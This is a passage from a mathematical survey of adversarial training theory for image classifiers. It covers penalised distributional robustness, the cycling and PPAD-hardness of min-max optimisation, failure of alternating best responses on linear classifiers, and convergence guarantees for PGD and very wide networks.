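For strong concavity, Wang and colleagues appeal to the link between robust optimisation and a related problem in which the adversary shifts the whole data distribution. One of the works they cite is *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018), by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. Their method replaces the hard budget with a charge for distance. Using squared Euclidean distance, the inner problem becomes

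$$P_\gamma(\theta, x) = \max_\delta\Big\{J(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

If the pixel gradient of the loss $J$ is Lipschitz with constant $L_{xx}$, then $J$ curves upwards by at most $L_{xx}$ in any direction. Subtracting the penalty lowers the curvature by $\gamma$ in every direction, so for $\gamma > L_{xx}$ the penalized loss is strongly concave in the pixels with $\mu = \gamma - L_{xx}$, however many local maxima $J$ has. The penalty does not involve the weights, so the weight update stays the same.

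The loss $J = \delta + 2\delta^2$ has $L_{xx} = 4$. Under the hard budget $|\delta| \le 1$, it has two local maxima, with loss 3 at $\delta = 1$ and loss 1 at $\delta = -1$. With $\gamma = 6$, the penalised objective is $\delta - \delta^2$, which has a single peak at $\delta = 0.5$, where the loss is 1.

At the maximum of the penalised problem, the pixel gradient equals $\gamma\delta$, so the size of the perturbation $\delta$ is the gradient norm divided by $\gamma$. This size varies from image to image and changes as the network trains, rather than being set in advance. A larger $\gamma$ makes the search easier but the perturbations smaller.

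The penalised value still gives a guarantee for fixed sizes, because by definition the loss at any perturbation of length up to $r$ is at most $P_\gamma + \gamma r^2/2$. In the example $P_\gamma = 0.25$, so the bound is 1 for $r = 0.5$, which equals the true maximum, and 3.25 for $r = 1$, where the true maximum is 3. Averaged over the data, the same inequality bounds the mean loss under any attack whose mean squared length is at most $r^2$. Sinha and colleagues consider this threat, which limits the adversary only on average. For example, moving one image in a hundred by $10r$ and leaving the rest unchanged gives the same mean squared length as moving every image by $r$.

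The bound is loose for the usual $\ell_\infty$ threat. A change of 8 levels in each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image has Euclidean length 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the bound includes a term of about $1.5\gamma$. Once $\gamma$ exceeds about 1.5, the bound is higher than 2.3, the cross-entropy loss from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. Since $\gamma$ must also exceed $L_{xx}$, the bound can improve on that only if the network's loss is very gently curved.

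The penalty also does not justify Wang and colleagues' assumption for their own algorithm, because it makes a different objective strongly concave. Their search maximises the original loss under a hard limit on the perturbation's size. On a ReLU network, even the penalised objective may not be strongly concave, because no quadratic can remove a V-shaped kink. For example, the function $|\delta| - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\delta^2$ has two equal peaks, at $1/\gamma$ and $-1/\gamma$, for every positive $\gamma$.

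## Why the joint min-max problem is harder than either half

If the loss is smooth, PGD takes on the order of 1/τ² steps to find a perturbation that is stationary to within a tolerance τ for fixed weights, and gradient descent finds nearly stationary weights for fixed perturbations at the same rate. Finding weights and perturbations that are stationary together can be much harder. It takes polynomially many steps if the loss is concave in the perturbations. Without concavity, hardness theorems published in 2026 rule out an efficient general method.

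### Min-max stationary points

Let $x$ be the choice of a player who wants to make $f(x,y)$ small, and $y$ the choice of a player who wants to make it large. In adversarial training, $x$ is the network's weights (not an image) and $y$ is the list of perturbations, one per training image. The theory usually assumes that the allowed sets $X$ and $Y$ are bounded, closed and convex. A pair $(x,y)$ is a min-max stationary point to within τ if

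$$\langle\nabla_x f(x,y),\,x'-x\rangle \ge -\tau \quad\text{and}\quad \langle\nabla_y f(x,y),\,y'-y\rangle \le \tau$$

for all $x'$ in $X$ and $y'$ in $Y$. In other words, each player's Frank-Wolfe gap is at most τ.

The natural algorithm is projected gradient descent-ascent, in which both players take a PGD step at once:

$$x_{t+1} = P_X\big(x_t - \eta\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t)\big), \qquad y_{t+1} = P_Y\big(y_t + \eta\nabla_y f(x_t,y_t)\big).$$

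It stays at a pair exactly when that pair is a min-max stationary point with τ = 0. Such a pair always exists for a smooth $f$, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a bounded, closed, convex set to itself has a fixed point.

Min-max stationarity is a weak condition. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example $f = -x^2 + y^2 + 4xy$, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between −2 and 2. Its only min-max stationary point is (0, 0), where $f$ is 0. But with $x = 0$, the maximising player could raise $f$ to 4 by moving $y$ to either end of its interval.

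### Why descent-ascent cycles

Take $f = xy$ on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. The only min-max stationary point is the origin. Away from the boundary, one step of descent-ascent gives $x' = x - \eta y$ and $y' = y + \eta x$, so

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With η = 0.5, the pair moves from (0.4, 0) to (0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.55), circling the origin as it drifts outwards. A smaller step size only slows the drift. Eventually a step leaves the square and projection puts the pair on an edge. Every point on an edge is at least 1 away from the origin, so the pair never comes closer than that again.

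Taking turns does not solve the problem. If the maximising player responds to the new $x$ instead of the old one, then away from the boundary the quantity $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ stays constant, so $(x, y)$ moves around an ellipse.

In minimisation, each PGD step with a small enough step size lowers $f$, so the method can never return to an earlier point. With two players, one lowers $f$ while the other raises it, and no such measure of progress exists in general.

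The cycling stops if the maximising player solves its problem completely before each move of $x$. It then chooses $y = 1$ when $x$ is positive and $y = -1$ when $x$ is negative, so $x$ descends the worst-case function $|x|$ and ends up within η of the minimum. Adversarial training is closer to this than to simultaneous steps because it runs a full search before each weight update, but only to the extent that the search finds the true maximum.

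### When the inner problem is concave

If $f$ is concave in $y$, its global maximum over $y$ can be found efficiently, and it is enough to update $y$ faster than $x$. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, do this by giving $y$ a much larger step size. They measure progress on the worst-case function $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$, because people who train robust classifiers usually want the classifier, not the perturbations.

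Suppose that $f$ is μ-strongly concave in $y$, and let κ = L/μ. As in Wang and colleagues' theorem, each $x$ then has a single best response, which moves by at most κ times any change in $x$. An ascent step shortens the distance from $y$ to the best response by a fixed factor. If $x$ moves slowly enough, $y$ stays close to the best response and the gradient for $x$ is nearly correct. Lin and colleagues prove that on the order of κ²/τ² gradient evaluations are enough. If $f$ is concave but not strongly concave, $\Phi$ can have kinks, and they prove that on the order of 1/τ⁶ evaluations are enough to make the gradient of its Moreau envelope small.

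Nouiehed and colleagues instead take several ascent steps for each descent step, and find a min-max stationary point in about $1/\tau^{3.5}$ gradient evaluations. They also have a result that does not need concavity. It uses the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which for $h(y) = -f(x,y)$ with minimum $h^*$ is

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h(y)\|_2^2 \ge \mu\,\big(h(y) - h^*\big).$$

Under this condition, every stationary $y$ is a global maximum of $f(x,\cdot)$, and about 1/τ² gradient evaluations suffice, up to a logarithmic factor. However, the theorem requires $y$ to be unconstrained, so it does not cover a perturbation budget.

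*Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) establishes the best possible rates for deterministic gradient methods when $f$ is smooth and concave in $y$, by proving lower bounds and giving an algorithm that matches them.

| Source | Inner problem | What the method finds | Gradient evaluations, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
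| Lin and colleagues | Strongly concave | Stationary point of Φ | κ²/τ² |
| Lin and colleagues | Concave | Stationary point of Φ | 1/τ⁶ |
| Nouiehed and colleagues | Concave | Min-max stationary point | 1/τ^3.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | Concave | Stationary point of Φ | 1/τ³ (optimal) |
| Pan and colleagues | Concave | Min-max stationary point | 1/τ^2.5 (optimal) |

Finding a stationary pair therefore takes less computation than finding a stationary point of the worst-case function, by a factor of about $1/\sqrt\tau$ when the other quantities are fixed.

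These guarantees can hold even when the function is not smooth. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, prove polynomial rates for non-smooth functions that are weakly convex in $x$ and concave in $y$.

Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima in the inner problem of adversarial training, so describing that problem as concave does not fit neural networks well. Lin and colleagues (2019) nevertheless list adversarial training as a typical problem with a concave inner part.

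### The end-of-the-line problem

The hardness theorems for losses without concavity use PPAD, a complexity class defined by a search problem on an enormous graph. The vertices are all the strings of $N$ bits, and two small circuits describe the edges. The circuit $S$ computes a proposed successor for each string, and $P$ computes a proposed predecessor. An edge runs from $u$ to $v$ if $S(u) = v$ and $P(v) = u$. Each vertex then has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. The all-zero string has an edge out but none in, so it starts a path. The problem is to find any other end of a path.

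The path may pass through a large share of the $2^N$ strings, and no known method for finding an end is always much faster than following the path.

PPAD contains every problem that reduces to the end-of-the-line problem in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if the end-of-the-line problem reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in PPAD, including computing Nash equilibria, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

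The two-player theorems apply at much looser tolerances than Fearnley and colleagues' one-player result. For example, they apply when the tolerance is 1 divided by a fixed power of the dimension $d$, and at that tolerance PGD would solve the one-player problem in polynomial time.

### Hardness when a joint constraint links the players

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gave the first result of this kind, proving that finding an approximate fixed point of projected descent-ascent is PPAD-complete. It also proved that any algorithm that can query only the values and gradients of $f$ needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

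Their proof needs a joint constraint that keeps $x$ close to $y$. A simpler version of the argument, from Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, shows why. It starts from a variational inequality: given a vector field $F$ on a cube, find a point $z$ with $\langle F(z), z'-z\rangle \ge 0$ for every $z'$ in the cube. If $F$ is the gradient of a function, $z$ is an ordinary stationary point. But a general field can swirl, and then the problem is PPAD-hard even for $F(z) = Dz + c$, with $D$ a matrix and $c$ a vector. Now let

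$$f(x,y) = \langle F(x),\, x-y\rangle .$$

The gradient in $y$ is $-F(x)$. The gradient in $x$ is $F(x)$ plus a term proportional to $x - y$, which is negligible when the constraint keeps $x$ and $y$ close. Both players' stationarity conditions then reduce to the variational inequality, so a min-max stationary point solves the hard problem.

This $f$ is quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$. The problem would be tractable if the players had independent constraints, so the difficulty here comes from the joint constraint. Adversarial training has no joint constraint, since the allowed perturbations of an image do not depend on the weights. It remained an open question for more than five years after these theorems whether min-max problems of that kind were hard.

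### Hardness with independent boxes

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni answered the question in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved that finding an approximate min-max stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses a point in its own cube $[0,1]^d$ and both $L$ and $1/\tau$ are polynomial in $d$.

Without the joint constraint, a hardness proof needs another way to keep $x$ near $y$. Proofs for other games often do this by rewarding one player for imitating the other. In a min-max problem the players' interests are opposed, so any incentive for one player to stay close is an incentive for the other to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead let the distance between the players vary and use it to encode information.

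Their proof uses a second PPAD-hard problem, PureCircuit, whose instance is a logic circuit with feedback loops. The task is to give each node the value 0, 1 or "undetermined" so that every gate's rule holds. Each node $v$ gets its own blocks of variables, $x^v$ and $y^v$. The node has value 0 if the blocks are close together and 1 if they are far apart. Leaving out a correction term, the objective is

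$$f(x,y) = \sum_v s_v(x,y)\,\langle Dx^v + c,\; x^v - y^v\rangle,$$

where $s_v$, between 0 and 1, is the value that the gate feeding node $v$ should produce, given the distances at the gate's inputs.

At a min-max stationary point, there are two main cases for each node:

- If $s_v = 0$, the node's own term vanishes. The correction term then keeps the blocks close, so the node correctly has value 0.
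- If $s_v = 1$, the term is switched on. Either the blocks are far apart and the node correctly has value 1, or they are close and, as in the proof with a joint constraint, $x^v$ solves the variational inequality.

So every stationary point contains a solution to the circuit or to the variational inequality. Bernasconi and Castiglioni build both from the same end-of-the-line instance, and either solution reveals the end of a path.

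The correction is necessary because moving a node's blocks also changes the inputs of later gates. This adds an unwanted force proportional to $x^v - y^v$, with an unknown coefficient $\Delta_v$. To cancel it, the construction gives each node $n$ copies of its blocks and adds the terms $M_i\|x_i^v - y_i^v\|_2^2$, with the numbers $M_i$ evenly spaced from negative to positive. In some copies, $M_i$ nearly cancels $\Delta_v$. In the others, the minimising player benefits from closing the distance between $x_i^v$ and $y_i^v$ if $M_i + \Delta_v$ is positive, and the maximising player does if it is negative. The distance in such a copy is at most of order $1/|M_i + \Delta_v|$, and these bounds add up to only about $\log n$. The unwanted force therefore grows much more slowly than the range of the $M_i$, so with enough copies that range is certain to cover it.

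### Exponentially many queries

The February theorem depends on the assumption that PPAD contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. In May 2026 Bernasconi and colleagues proved a lower bound without this assumption. Any algorithm that finds a min-max stationary point on two cubes by querying values and gradients of $f$ needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$, even when τ shrinks only polynomially with $d$. The bound holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries and can also query higher derivatives up to any fixed order.

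Bernasconi and colleagues keep the structure of the February proof but replace both of its ingredients. An algorithm that can read the whole circuit needs no queries, so they add a gate whose rule is a black box. They also replace the linear variational inequality with the problem of finding a fixed point of a smooth map. Exponential query bounds for fixed points date back to 1989, but the maps in that work do not have continuous derivatives, so they prove a new bound for smooth maps.

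Their theorem does not cover a tolerance τ that stays constant as the dimension $d$ grows. They left open whether some algorithm could solve this case with, say, $d^{O(1/\tau)}$ queries, which is polynomial in $d$ for each fixed τ.

### Quadratic functions and two variables

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) that the min-max problem is hard even for quadratic polynomials, at tolerances polynomial in 1/d. It remains hard when no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. Such a function is a sum of products like $x_1x_2$ and $x_1y_1$, plus linear terms. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues independently proved hardness for quadratics in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), using games between two teams whose members share a payoff but choose their actions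 separately.

The problem is much easier when each player has only one variable, because an exhaustive search over a grid on the square needs only on the order of $1/\tau^2$ queries. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\tau$ queries, the same order as for minimisation on a square. It also proves that the problem is as hard as any in PPAD ∩ PLS when τ can be exponentially small, which again matches minimisation. The theorems show an exponential gap between minimisation and min-max only when the number of variables grows.

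### Stationary pairs and robust networks

Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that their theorem explains why practitioners have trouble training adversarial systems. The link is plausible, but min-max stationarity and robustness are different properties. Suppose $x$ is chosen to minimise $f = (x-y)^2$ and $y$ to maximise it, with both variables between 0 and 1. Both gradients are zero wherever $x = y$, so (0, 0) is a min-max stationary point. But at $x = 0$ the worst-case loss is 1, reached at $y = 1$. The most robust choice is $x = ½$, with a worst-case loss of ¼ at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$. Neither of these perturbations forms a stationary pair with $x = ½$, because moving $x$ towards the chosen $y$ would lower the loss.

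An algorithm could find a stationary pair with poor weights, or it could find the best weights without ever reaching a stationary pair that includes a worst perturbation. The PPAD theorems do not rule out the second outcome. The obstacle there is that finding or checking the worst perturbation is NP-hard, even when the weights are fixed.

The theorems also describe only the worst function of each size, and the functions in the proofs are enormous. The February construction uses more than $2^{64}$ copies of each node's variables. In the May construction, the exponent in the query bound grows like the 36th root of $d$, which is only about 1.5 for a million variables. Sharper proofs may improve these figures, but the current proofs imply nothing about a network of practical size.

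Trained networks may also have structure that makes the problem easy. For example, suppose a large network has weights that fit every allowed version of every training image with zero squared error. Zero is the lowest possible loss, so the gradient with respect to the weights is zero. The loss is also zero throughout each box, so the pixel gradients are zero there. These weights therefore form a min-max stationary point with any allowed perturbations.

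### Alternating best responses on a linear classifier

Even an easy problem can defeat a poor way of alternating between the players. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a linear classifier that predicts a label $y$ of +1 or −1 from the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, where $x$ is now a vector of input features. Its loss is

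$$\max\{0,\, 1 - y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle\} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

averaged over the data. The worst perturbation in an $\ell_\infty$ budget has a formula, $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, so the inner search is exact. In each round, the adversary perturbs all the data against the current classifier, and the defender then trains a new classifier to optimality on the perturbed data.

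Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its average value, $y\mu_i$ for label $y$, satisfies $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$. If the classifier gives such a feature a positive weight, the attack cancels or reverses the feature's average relation to the label, and the retrained classifier gives it a negative or zero weight. The next attack pushes the feature in the opposite direction, and its weight becomes positive or zero again.

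A small example has two features, $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.1y$, with ε = 0.3 and λ = 1. The attack always reduces the first feature to $0.7y$, so that feature's weight settles at 0.7. When the second feature's weight is positive, the attack changes the feature to $-0.2y$, and retraining sets the weight to −0.2. When the weight is negative, the attack changes the feature to $0.4y$, and retraining sets the weight to 0.4. The second weight therefore alternates between −0.2 and 0.4 forever.

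Balcan and colleagues prove that $w$ fails to converge for a class of distributions with one informative feature and many weakly informative, non-robust features, if λ and the number of non-robust features are large enough. The game still has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight and is (0.7, 0) in the example. An adversary can keep the defender at this classifier by shifting the second feature to exactly zero, where it carries no information.

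The worst-case loss of this classifier is convex in $w$, so computing a robust solution is easy. The failure comes from retraining fully against an outdated attack. If the weights are instead changed by an update of size 0.1 after each exact attack, the second weight moves from 0.4 to 0.34 and eventually stays within 0.04 of zero. Ordinary adversarial training also updates the weights a little at a time, so the theorem does not directly apply to it, but Balcan and colleagues report that it also failed to converge in their experiments.

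## Networks for which adversarial training is proved to work

Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier is easy to train robustly because the worst perturbation has a formula. Networks with hidden layers have no such formula in general, and most theorems about complete training runs either don't analyse the attack or assume that it finds the worst perturbation exactly. Mianjy and Arora do analyse the attack, which is PGD, but their theorem covers only data that a linear classifier could classify correctly.

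### The worst perturbation of a linear model

The logistic loss of a linear classifier, $\ln(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle})$, falls as the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ rises. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the worst perturbation is therefore the same as for Balcan and colleagues' loss, $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. It lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the most that the budget allows, so the worst-case loss is

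$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ln\big(1+e^{-y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle}\big) = \ln\big(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big).$$

For an $\ell_2$ budget, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,w/\|w\|_2$, and $\|w\|_2$ replaces $\|w\|_1$ in the exponent.

The fast gradient sign step gives the exact $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, as Haldar and Song also derive. Signed PGD reaches the same perturbation from any starting point if its step sizes add up to at least $2\varepsilon$.

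The exponent on the right is a convex function of $w$, so the worst-case loss is convex too. The remaining question is how gradient descent on the weights behaves when a weight is zero, since $\|w\|_1$ is not differentiable there.

### Large steps on a linear classifier

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that gradient descent on this worst-case loss, with any constant step size, converges in direction to the weights with the largest robust margin. They assume that some linear classifier correctly classifies every allowed version of every training point. Earlier work needed step sizes exponentially small in $\sqrt d$.

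One of their examples has two points with label +1, at (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and a budget of ¼. Ordinary training tends to the direction (0.89, 0.45), which uses both features. The attack can erase the second feature of the first point, so adversarial training tends to (1, 0). It converges very slowly, with the distance from the limiting direction shrinking like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the robustness margin also converges slowly in a non-linear network under gradient descent.

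The loss falls roughly like $1/t$ on any one dataset, but no rate holds uniformly over datasets. For every budget below 2 and every large enough number of steps $T$, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which, whatever the step size, the loss after $T$ steps is still above a constant that depends only on the budget. If training continues forever, the loss increases infinitely many times. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the loss falls at every step from some point on, and a step size proportional to $T$ brings it down to roughly $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps.

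The dataset is a single point with one feature equal to 2 and $16T^4$ features equal to $1/(4T^2)$. The attack can flip the sign of each small feature, so that feature's weight jumps back and forth across zero, like the second weight in Balcan and colleagues' example. With a large step size $\eta$, the big feature adds at most $4\eta T$ to the robust margin in $T$ steps, while the small ones together subtract at least $\eta\varepsilon T^2/2$. The construction rules out a general theorem, but it needs 1.6 billion features for $T = 100$, so it does not imply that training will be slow on ordinary data.

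Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights when the adversarial examples are held fixed. In ordinary training, sharpness typically rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed near that value. In adversarial training, it rose, then oscillated with a downward trend. Small random perturbations of the images did not produce this decline, which suggests that the attack causes it, rather than the changing training data alone.

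### Exact learning curves in high dimension

For squared error and an $\ell_2$ budget, the attack adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ to the size of the residual $r = \langle w,x\rangle - y$, so the worst-case loss is

$$(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_2)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_2 + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

*Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent on a family of models that includes this one. Each update uses the exact attack on a new data point drawn from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. As the dimension grows, the random learning curve concentrates around the solution of a system of differential equations, so this solution predicts the whole curve, not just a bound on it.

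A simple case shows what the attack does to training. If the data come from one centred Gaussian and the labels have no noise, $r$ is Gaussian too, and the average of $|r|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the square root of $V = \mathbb{E}\,r^2$. The average worst-case loss then depends only on $V$ and $\|w\|_2$, and its gradient is

$$\Big(1 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\|w\|_2}{\sqrt V}\Big)\nabla V + 2\Big(\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\sqrt V}{\|w\|_2}\Big)w .$$

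The first term is the ordinary gradient with an adjustable learning rate, and the second shrinks the weights by an adjustable amount. Sabelli proves the corresponding statement for the stochastic algorithm, up to constants that do not depend on the dimension.

Sabelli also proves that, in this case, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser. The gradient on a single adversarially perturbed example has a factor $|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which stays positive at any non-zero minimiser, so a fixed learning rate keeps moving the weights away from it. In ordinary noiseless least squares, every residual is zero at the minimum, so the updates shrink to zero as the weights approach it.

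### Very wide networks

When a network has a hidden layer, the worst perturbation no longer has a closed form. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) avoid needing one with an argument that works for any attack. They add a projection, absent from ordinary training, that keeps the weights of a very wide ReLU network in a small ball around their random starting values. Inside the ball, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, so the loss on any fixed set of perturbed images is almost convex in them.

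Let $J_t$ be the average loss on the images that the attack returns at step $t$, and let $\theta^*$ be any other weights in the ball. If each $J_t$ is convex with gradients of norm at most $B$, the standard argument for gradient descent gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} J_t(\theta_t) \le \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} J_t(\theta^*) + \frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|_2^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta B^2}{2}.$$

This holds even if an opponent chooses each $J_t$ after seeing the current weights. For any attack, $J_t(\theta^*)$ is at most the worst-case loss of $\theta^*$. So if some robust network exists near the starting point, training reaches a low loss against the attack it uses.

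However, the left side contains only the perturbations that the attack found. The theorem also holds for an attack that always returns the clean image, and training against that attack is ordinary training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the attack used in training, and that stronger attacks give stronger guarantees.

The widths are enormous. Let $\xi$ be the permitted excess over the best worst-case loss in the ball, $H$ the number of layers and $R$ the radius of the ball before scaling. Up to constants, the deep-network theorem needs a width of at least

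$$\max\{R^9H^{16}/\xi^7,\; d^2\}.$$

With ten layers, $R = 1$ and $\xi = 0.1$, this is $10^{23}$ units per layer. For two layers and a smooth activation, a width of order $R^4/\xi^2$ is enough and the projection is unnecessary, but the radius needed to reach a robust network may be huge. For the squared ReLU activation, Gao and colleagues find that the width grows like $1/\xi^{d+1}$ up to a logarithm, where $d$ is 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

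Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove this exponential dependence on dimension for two-layer ReLU networks, without a projection on the weights. They assume that all training inputs have length 1 and that any two are at least a distance $s > 2\varepsilon$ apart, with an $\ell_2$ budget. If $x'$ is an allowed version of $x_i$, its inner product with $x_i$ is at least $1-\varepsilon^2/2$. Its inner product with any other training point is at most $1-(s-\varepsilon)^2/2$. The difference between these two bounds is $q/2$, where

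$$q = s(s-2\varepsilon).$$

A polynomial that is close to 1 above this gap and close to 0 below it can therefore indicate which training point an input came from. They multiply one such polynomial per training point by that point's label, add up the results, and show that a wide network near its random start can approximate the sum. A smaller gap requires a higher-degree polynomial. The required width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\xi)^{1/q}$, where $n$ is the number of training points and $\xi$ is now the target loss.

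Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues use the values $s = 1.22$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ to argue that the assumption is reasonable. With these values, 50,000 images and a target loss of 0.1, $(n/\xi)^{1/q}$ is about 14,000. A single pair of images only 0.3 apart raises it to about $10^{95}$. The researchers found few close pairs in a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images and suggest leaving such images out.

Gao and colleagues prove that a family of classifiers able to fit any $n$ well-separated points robustly has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$, whereas fitting them without robustness needs only about $n$. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.) This result is a reason to use larger networks for robust fitting, but it doesn't justify networks so wide that their weights hardly have to change during training.

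### Reflecting the loss

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) analyse both the attack and the training. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ leaky ReLU units, $\sigma(u) = \max\{\alpha u, u\}$ with $0 < \alpha \le 1$. Training changes only the hidden weights $W$, while the output weights keep their random signs and a common size, taken here as $1/\sqrt m$. The attack is plain PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget. It starts at the clean input and returns the best point it visits.

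Let $z$ be the network's output multiplied by the true label, so that a negative $z$ means a mistake. The usual attack maximises $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. Mianjy and Arora reflect this loss about the origin and maximise

$$-\ln(1+e^{z})$$

instead. Both functions fall as $z$ rises, so they have exactly the same maximisers. Their slopes differ, however. If $p = 1/(1+e^z)$ is the probability that the network gives the wrong label, the usual loss has a slope of size $p$ and the reflected loss a slope of size $1-p$. When the network is confident and correct, the usual gradient almost vanishes and the reflected one does not.

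One example is the one-dimensional classifier $z = 10x$ at $x = 1$, with a budget slightly above 1 and a step size of 0.01. Plain PGD crosses the decision boundary after 11 steps with the reflected loss and after about 22,000 with the usual loss.

Reflection also makes the proof work. Maximising the reflected loss is the same as minimising $h(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, which is convex in $z$. The network is piecewise linear in its input and has no bias terms, so at the current point $x^t$ its output equals $\langle\nabla f(x^t), x^t\rangle$. Freeze that gradient and let $z_t(u) = y\langle\nabla f(x^t), u\rangle$. Then $h(z_t(u))$ is convex in $u$, and for any target perturbation $x^*$

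$$\langle \nabla_x h(z(x^t)),\, x^t - x^*\rangle \ge h(z(x^t)) - h(z_t(x^*)).$$

A PGD step therefore brings $x^t$ closer to $x^*$ as long as $h$ is much higher at $x^t$ than at $x^*$. With the usual loss, PGD would maximise a convex function, and the corresponding inequality would no longer bound how much better $x^*$ is than $x^t$.

The frozen network $z_t$ can still differ from the real one at $x^*$, because some hidden units switch slope between the two points. To absorb this error, the theorem assumes that $x^*$ fools the network by a clear margin, $z(x^*) \le -\beta\|W\|_F$, where $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and

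$$\beta \ge 2\varepsilon(1-\alpha).$$

If the step size satisfies $\eta \le 1/\|W\|_F^2$, then after $T$ steps PGD returns a point $\hat x$ with

$$p(x^*) \le 2\,p(\hat x) + \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{\eta T}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\|W\|_F = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the last term is $4/T$, so 80 steps reduce it to 0.05.

Because of the factor 2, $\hat x$ may not fool the network even after a very long search. An inequality from the middle of the proof is stronger in this respect:

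$$h(z(\hat x)) \le 2h\big(z(x^*)/2\big) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\eta T}.$$

It implies that a long enough search does find a misclassified point whenever $p(x^*)$ exceeds about 0.854.

### Which inputs the theorem covers

The margin condition is much more restrictive than it looks. With output weights of size $1/\sqrt m$, moving an input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes $z$ by at most $\varepsilon\|W\|_F$. If an allowed $x^*$ satisfies the condition, the clean input $x$ must therefore have

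$$z(x) \le (\varepsilon-\beta)\|W\|_F \le (2\alpha-1)\,\varepsilon\|W\|_F .$$

For a slope $\alpha$ below ½, the right side is negative, so the network misclassifies the clean input. The theorem then never applies to the most important case, a correctly classified input with an adversarial example nearby. Leaky ReLU units commonly have slopes far below ½.

The true restriction seems to be even tighter. The proof bounds the distance between $x^*$ and $x^t$ by $\varepsilon$, but two points in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can be $2\varepsilon$ apart. Correcting this doubles the required $\beta$ and raises the critical slope from ½ to ¾.

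Mianjy and Arora show that shrinking the output weights can make $\beta$ arbitrarily small. But this shrinks every output of the network in the same proportion, so it does not extend the guarantee to more inputs. The restriction disappears only at $\alpha = 1$, where the network is linear and the attack has a formula anyway.

### From the attack to a trained network

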